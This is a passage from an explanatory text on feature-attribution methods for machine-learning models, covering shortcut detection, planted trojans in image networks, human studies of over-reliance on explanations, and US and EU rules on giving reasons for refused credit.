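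If a heatmap misses the area radiologists outlined as diseased, the method may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful and the network may rely on something else, such as a timestamp. A heatmap inside the outline is also ambiguous, because an unfaithful method may highlight the disease just because it has sharp edges. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the network uses. For instance, they could erase the timestamps and check whether the network's predictions change. If the network clearly relies on the disease, agreement with radiologists becomes a reasonable test of the method.

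Zhou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to studies that compare attributions with words people highlighted or with established facts about cancer. A language model may use grammatical quirks that no reader would highlight, and a medical model may rely on signals that aren't in the textbooks.

### Training a model on the desired explanation

If experts can mark the right evidence, developers can also use their markings in training. Explanation-guided learning adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong predictions:

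total penalty = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the model's attribution is from the area that people marked, and λ sets the weight of this error. Developers hope that the model will learn to rely on the marked area, but it might learn only to produce attribution maps that match that area more closely.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with small pictures of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. Networks had to identify the clothing, but the training images also contained a shortcut that often matched the label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The researchers compared four kinds of guidance:

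| What training adds | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| a penalty for attribution outside the clothing | the map |
| a penalty for maps that don't match the clothing's shape | the map |
| copies of the images that show only the clothing | the training data |
| a penalty for confident predictions when the clothing is missing | the training data |

To see whether the networks' behaviour had changed, they tested them on images in which the shortcut no longer matched the label. Guidance that acted on the maps increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Guidance that acted on the training data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Most of that gain came from showing the clothing alone, which worked best when the shortcut was a corner square or a background. It worked less well for the tint, because cutting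 out the background leaves the tint on the clothing.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested each network on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. This test directly measures what a network relies on, without attribution. Networks trained on the clothing alone moved most reliably towards using the clothing, while the penalties on the maps had smaller and less consistent effects.

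How much the maps improved also depended on the explanation method. Training used the input gradient to measure explanation error, and the improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which don't use gradients. Someone who controls a model can manipulate its explanations to hide problems with the model.

In one case, a network had learned to rely heavily on the corner square. After training with all four kinds of guidance, it was more accurate without the shortcut, relied more on the clothing, and produced maps that focused on the clothing. Yet the maps did worse on a deletion test than before. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network had. The original maps had looked wrong because they highlighted the square, but they were more faithful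 because the network was using it.

The experiment used artificial shortcuts and only one kind of attribution during training, so the balance could differ for medical images or other methods. Results could also be better when the marked area reflects a known cause. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target maps came from the physical stress around the crack tip rather than from a person's idea of which areas the network should use.

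## Finding a model's faults with explanations

An operator usually needs to explain one decision, but a developer or auditor wants to know whether the whole model is sound. High accuracy on held-out data (cases kept out of training) doesn't show this, because those cases often contain the same spurious features as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used the number could do well on held-out cases and fail on new patients. If an attribution listed "patient ID" among the most influential features, a developer would see the problem immediately.

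### Choosing which cases to read

Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations, so LIME comes with a procedure for choosing a few, called submodular pick. The user decides how many cases to inspect, and the procedure looks for a set whose explanations cover as many important features as possible:

1. Compute a LIME explanation for every case. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's coefficient in case i, ignoring its sign.
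2. Give each feature an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).
3. Pick the case that adds the most coverage, which is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Repeat until the set is full.

Finding the best set is too slow for large datasets. Picking one case at a time guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, because a case never adds more coverage later than it would have added earlier.

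Suppose an auditor has time to read two of these three loan applications. LIME's coefficients are exact here, because no applicant has both a salary and savings.

| Applicant (salary, savings, record) | LIME coefficients | Coverage alone | Coverage added after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0, 1) | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 1.73 | |
| B (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| C (0, 0.5, 0) | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

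A and B tie for first place. If the procedure picks A, B adds nothing new, so C comes next. The auditor sees all three features in two explanations. The procedure also needs features that mean the same thing in every case. Ribeiro and colleagues left images for future work because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

A varied selection of explanations isn't necessarily a typical one. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tested general rules that a reader might draw from 1, 10 or 30 SHAP explanations of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence the word "memorable" scored 0.48, which suggests that words more positive than "memorable" should score at least as much, but only 3.1% of them did. With ten explanations, just one of the rules they tried held for more than 80% of the words it covered. Rules drawn from sentences chosen by submodular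 pick were generally less accurate than rules drawn from random sentences, because submodular pick under-represents common words. Rules that started from a belief about how the model should work also did badly.

### LIME's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested in three experiments whether people could find faults by reading LIME explanations. The first two used a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers removed many such words by hand, trained a second classifier, and tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

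| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers showed crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion explanations from both classifiers side by side, and asked which would do better in the real world. Each person saw six posts, with six words per explanation. Most chose correctly with either LIME or the greedy method, which removes one word at a time. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with posts chosen at random.

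In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each read ten explanations and marked words to delete, and the researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people worked in the first round, five new people worked on each of the resulting classifiers in the second, and five more worked on each of those in the third, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages and spent only about 11 minutes on each chain of three rounds. They removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts and 157 when the posts were random.

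In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. In other photographs, the classifier then labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

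| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, even for a small sample. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the students might have spotted the snow anyway. The fault was also easy to recognize. Snow is easy to name and fills a large part of a picture, and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it. The newsgroup experiments had a similar advantage, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

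### Shortcuts in models that nobody built to fail

Researchers have also found faults that nobody planted, which they often call "Clever Hans" behaviour after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when their faces were hidden.

The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a picture of a horse, the heatmap of a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while that of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's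 source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of the dataset's use.

The researchers then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These results are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they don't depend on the explanation method being faithful.

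Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and people miss things, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar ones. A person then needs to look only at the groups. For horses, the method found four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in upright photographs, a tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

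The analysis also found a fault in the neural network. To make photographs square, the researchers had padded their edges, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and padding the photographs differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, perhaps because blue at the edge of an aeroplane picture looks like sky.

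Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut. They did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

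Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but also often highlighted arrows, image edges, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

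The drop in performance on Spanish X-rays had shown that something was wrong before the saliency maps did. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that exist there too. For instance, their networks could recognize a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays, so a difference in infection rates between men and women could improve the results in both places, even without any sign of disease in the image. Explanations can help find shortcuts that such a test would miss.

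### Faults that the reader doesn't know about

Published discoveries of faults don't show how often people read a faulty model's heatmaps and notice nothing. To measure that, researchers plant faults and test whether people or methods can detect them.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods. To plant a spurious feature, they put every bird in the training photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on photographs of the backgrounds alone. The methods' maps reflected this reliance on the background. They closely resembled the maps for the background without an animal, with a structural similarity of 0.78 to 0.98. Against a plain outline of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which did best on ROAR,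 scored below 0.08.

Other faults were harder to see in the maps. A network trained with 10% of its images deliberately given the wrong label produced maps for those images that looked much like the maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps for an image of clothing also looked similar whether the network was trained on clothing or on handwritten digits.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

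| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most testers said that the map for the model with spurious backgrounds didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended that model. Explanations matter most in this case, because a model that relies on the background can still name the right breed.

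A second study tested faults that the reader might not know to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature to an image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. The table gives their structural similarity scores for the tag on hand X-rays. A score of 1 means that two maps are identical.

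| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, X-ray with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, X-ray with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models, X-ray without tag: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

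The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so an auditor who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a sound model relies on it. The third row represents an auditor who happens to inspect only X-rays without a tag, and the researchers conclude that the methods give no useful warning in that case. By their own rule of thumb, though, the similarity is weak for three of the four methods, so the maps do differ. But an auditor could not identify the tag from a slightly different map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even in images that had it.

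The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features. Without explanations, both groups gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad, the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses, so someone has to think of the tag before they can test for it.

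### Can a program see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how the 2022 study measured success. They show that under their version of its scoring, heatmaps of pure noise get nearly the same similarity scores as ideal ones (0.965 against 1.000 for finding a known feature). They propose replacing the human reader with a classifier that predicts from a single heatmap whether it came from a faulty model.

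For each planted feature, 100 faulty and 100 sound models were trained on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, then judged whether each of the other 60 models was faulty or sound. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Planted feature | All images | Images of the affected class without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 84% |
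| Vertical stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 86% |

The heatmaps therefore contain information about the fault even when the planted feature is absent, although people often can't see it. But the classifier learned from dozens of models with the same fault, and someone who can build that training set already knows what to look for. The experiment doesn't show how an auditor could find the information in a single model with an unknown fault.

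### Planted trojans

A trojan is a hidden association that someone plants during training so that a particular trigger in the input produces an output they chose. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image network in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). One made the network classify photographs containing a smiley emoji as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time.

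They tested 16 attribution methods on the trojans whose trigger was a small patch, using images that contained the patch. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its attribution map and the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though saliency maps, LIME and Shapley sampling slightly beat the detector on average. The measure is strict, since a method that highlights only the eyes of an emoji patch would score poorly even though a person might understand the map at once. Still, the trojans were strong and the methods were given images containing the trigger, so real faults could well be harder to find.

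An auditor normally wouldn't have those images. If no photograph in the test set contains a smiley emoji, no attribution map can highlight one. Casper and colleagues also tested methods that don't need an example of the fault, because they generate images to trigger a chosen output. They showed the generated images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With any single method, people chose correctly at most half of the time on average, compared with one time in eight by guessing.

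### Why the results differ

An attribution shows where the influential features are, but not which of their properties matter. A source tag in the corner of a horse photograph is easy to find this way, because nothing there should help identify the animal. If a heatmap highlights the lungs in an X-ray, however, the network may be responding to signs of disease or to the image's contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast differ between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a widely available collection of chest X-rays. These properties affect the whole image, so a heatmap could not reveal them by highlighting a particular region.

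Explanations of models that use tabular data have the same problem. An attribution can show that a lender's model uses postcodes, but not that the postcodes stand in for race. QII can reveal such a proxy, but only if the auditor thinks to compare racial groups.

The reader therefore has to supply the missing explanation. The students knew what snow was and had just seen two mistakes involving it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a second classifier whose heatmaps looked normal, and DeGrave and colleagues knew that their networks failed on X-rays from other hospitals. In the tests with unknown faults, people had few such clues. The published successes are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish papers about heatmaps in which they noticed nothing unusual.

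After the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues advise starting with a suspicion. An auditor who suspects a visible tag should compute attributions for images that contain it, and for the class it might predict. But an auditor who can name the tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto other images and checking whether the predictions change. Attribution is most valuable for raising suspicions in the first place, and it was weakest at this in the experiments with uninformed readers. Grouping heatmaps over a whole dataset seems more promising than reading a few of them, since it uncovered the aeroplane padding after manual inspection had failed.

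Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. The COVIDx study tested whether networks that each detect one suspected shortcut could separate positive X-rays from negative ones. It found no sharpness or contrast shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, names shortcuts as a major reason why so few COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use. Its software automatically checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to review.

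## Helping people judge individual decisions

A loan officer or a doctor has to accept or override one prediction at a time, often within minutes, whereas an auditor can spend weeks looking for faults in a model. Researchers test whether an attribution helps with these individual decisions by measuring whether people can predict the model's output, whether they catch its errors, and whether the person and the model together do better than either alone. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Someone may predict a model's output perfectly without knowing when it is wrong, and a person and model together can become more accurate even as the person catches fewer of the model's errors.

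### Predicting what the model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of that input.

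Many early tests asked people to predict a model's output on a case while showing them an explanation of that same case. A LIME explanation usually includes the predicted probability, which gives away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used one neural network that classified film reviews and another that predicted income from census records. In the forward test, each student studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, predicted its output for new cases, studied the same 16 with explanations, and predicted again. The researchers balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

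The table shows the change in students' accuracy after they received explanations, with forward and counterfactual tests combined. Before receiving explanations, students were right 70.7% of the time on census records and 62.7% on reviews.

| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points | +1.0 |
| Anchor: a rule that almost guarantees the prediction | +5.0 | +1.7 |
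| Prototype: the most similar known case | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Decision boundary: small edits that flip the prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 13% of the time. Oddly, students who saw LIME's scores along with three other explanations gained almost nothing, though they may have had too much to read. LIME could still have a real advantage on tables, because the same few columns appear in every record and a reader can learn how the model treats them, whereas each film review has different words.

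The students also rated the explanations. Their ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped them in the counterfactual test, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that the students always saw the cases without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They instead recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to one condition. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new images without heatmaps, so they had to rely on a rule they had learned.

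One of the three tasks reused the wolves and huskies from LIME's experiment, with a model that relied on the background. Another used leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The last used ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. Each score below is the accuracy of people who saw heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so 1 means no benefit. The control heatmap marked whatever naturally draws the eye and contained no information about the model.

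| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the wolves and huskies task, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. On ImageNet it came last, and no method beat having no heatmap. With about 30 people per condition, the small differences may be noise, but the difference between tasks is too large to ignore. Colin and colleagues found that none of the usual faithfulness measures predicted when a method would help people. Better predictors were measures of how complicated a heatmap looked, or how hard it was to tell which property of the highlighted area mattered.

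Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as participants. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* includes the warning that such simulators "can bypass explanations". If a language model can work out the answer from the input alone, its success does not show whether the explanation would help a person.

### Catching errors and working as a team

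People who can predict a model still need to know when to overrule it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). In many earlier experiments, the model was far more accurate than the participants, so they could do no better than accept every answer. Bansal and colleagues chose models about as accurate as people for two tasks, judging whether reviews were positive or negative and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People benefited from the model's advice, and teams could outperform both the person and the model. Explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

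Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked people to accept or reject an image classifier's label for a photograph. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people similar images from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, probably because a heatmap for the wrong breed also highlights the dog's face, which looks sensible.

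Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report the most relevant experiment for medicine in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six cases, they also saw a model's predictions. Some of these came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray.

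| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from working without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 |

Most of the gain with the standard model came from the prediction itself. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, a gain that was not statistically significant, even though they could highlight parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis. These were written cases, so clinicians might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift. But the result casts serious doubt on the idea that doctors can use explanations to catch a model's errors.

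Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Teams gained when the person alone was better than the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well teams did.

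*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which non-experts used a classifier's advice on two tasks, one based on census records and the other on short biographies. Participants saw either highlighted features, two similar examples with known answers, or neither. Only the examples improved overall performance. On the census task, people who saw highlighted features did worse than those who saw neither aid. For a typical decision of this kind, operators should therefore not treat an attribution as a safeguard against the model's errors unless they have tested it with the people who will use it.

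### Why explanations increase acceptance

Suppose a loan officer reviews a model's decisions to approve or refuse loans, and overturning a wrong decision always makes it right. Without explanations, the officer accepts 85% of the model's correct decisions and 60% of its wrong ones. An explanation then makes the model look competent, which raises both figures by 10 points. The table shows how this affects the final decisions for a good model and for one that is usually wrong. The last row is for an explanation that helps the officer tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

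| | Correct decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Final accuracy, model right 80% of the time | Final accuracy, model right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 60% | 76% | 53.5% |
| Explanation that only reassures | 95% | 70% | 82% | 49.5% |
| Explanation that helps with checking | 90% | 30% | 86% | 76% |

The reassuring explanation improves the good model's results by six points, although the officer catches 30% of its errors instead of 40%. In a trial that measured only final accuracy, this would look like a success. On cases where the model usually errs, the same explanation makes the decisions worse. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and an operator can detect it only by measuring acceptance of correct and wrong outputs separately.

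Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, rather than simply trusting it. In five studies with 731 participants, an AI suggested the exit to a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people could check the suggestion much faster than they could solve the maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. An explanation that took as much work to follow as solving the maze didn't have this benefit. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

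Most attributions don make it easier to check whether the model's answer is right. If a loan model gives a low salary a large negative score, the officer still has to judge whether this applicant would repay. If a heatmap covers the lungs, a doctor still has to judge whether the shadow there is pneumonia. Attributions do make some other checks easier. If the largest negative score belongs to a missed payment, the officer can compare that one entry with the bank's records, which is much faster than checking the whole file. This would catch errors in the input, but not a case where the entries are right and the model has learned to draw the wrong conclusion from them.

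In the tasks where explanations helped, people could recognize or check what the explanation showed them. In the wolf and husky task, the model followed one simple rule, the heatmap showed where to look, and anyone could name what was there. For the leaves, heatmaps pointed non-experts to a distinguishing part that they could recognize on the next leaf. In a hard maze, people can check a suggested route by following it. ImageNet errors, by contrast, have many different causes, so a rule learned from one photograph often doesn't help with the next.

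### When practitioners misread the scores

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalized additive model, a readable type of model that includes the explainable boosting machine from an earlier section. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart from a well-known package as a reason to believe the model was ready to use.

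The readable model had the same problem, so replacing an opaque classifier doesn't fully solve it. A person has to know which reference input a score depends on before drawing any conclusion from it. Charts usually leave out the reference input, or show it only as an "expected value" on an axis.

### What US law requires for a refused applicant

The person affected by a decision has different needs from the operator. A ranked list like Mr. X's income report can reveal a wrong entry or give the person grounds to suspect discrimination. It is much less dependable for deciding what to change, because a feature's score doesn't generally show which way the output would move if that feature changed.

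The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, already entitle refused applicants to the lender's reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the principal reasons and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

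The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. In the terms of earlier sections, a lender may choose between two reference inputs, and the choice can change the answer. Take the loan applicant with a salary of 0.2, savings of 0.1 and a perfect record, who scores 0.44 and is refused. To keep the arithmetic short, one invented typical applicant stands for each group:

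| | Salary | Savings | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Typical applicant just above the pass mark | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Typical applicant overall | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Points lost against the pass-mark group | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Points lost against all applicants | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.36 |

One method gives salary as the main reason, and the other gives savings. Both answers are acceptable, but neither shows the applicant that an extra 0.08 of either salary or savings would have been enough.

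These methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. An opaque classifier has none, so a lender would have to estimate them, for instance with Shapley values. The commentary also allows other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but attribution methods disagree with each other, which makes that similarity hard to demonstrate. The requirement to name only factors actually scored favours interventional replacement, since conditional replacement could put an unused column in the notice. With LIME, two runs on the same file may produce different reasons.

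An attribution may also explain the wrong thing. According to the commentary, listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. If an applicant passes the model's scoring and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons have to come from the officer's review, so an attribution of the model's output can't supply them.

### The present state of US guidance

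The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or not specific. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives general grounds, including a policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and states that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

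Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal Regulation B, which they interpreted, but the CFPB amended it in 2026, with effect from July 21. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes as ending liability for disparate impact (when a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate), narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricting special-purpose credit programmes. The duty to give reasons isn't among them. Those reasons may now matter more to applicants, since unequal outcomes alone no longer support a claim under the regulation.

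*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026, requiring lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawn Circular 2022-03 has a very similar number and subject, so this may be a mix-up, and lenders shouldn't rely on the report without the original document.

Bank supervisors have also moved away from detailed rules. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaces earlier guidance and rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets said that the OCC's separate framework for supervising AI ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without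 a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already gives most refused applicants a right to reasons, but it gives no one outside the bank a routine way to check that those reasons match the model.

Some states are adding their own duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing all the data lets a customer find an error that a list of four reasons would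 omit, though it doesn't show which entries affected the decision.

### The European right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was contrary to the facts.

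The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to reach a particular result. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

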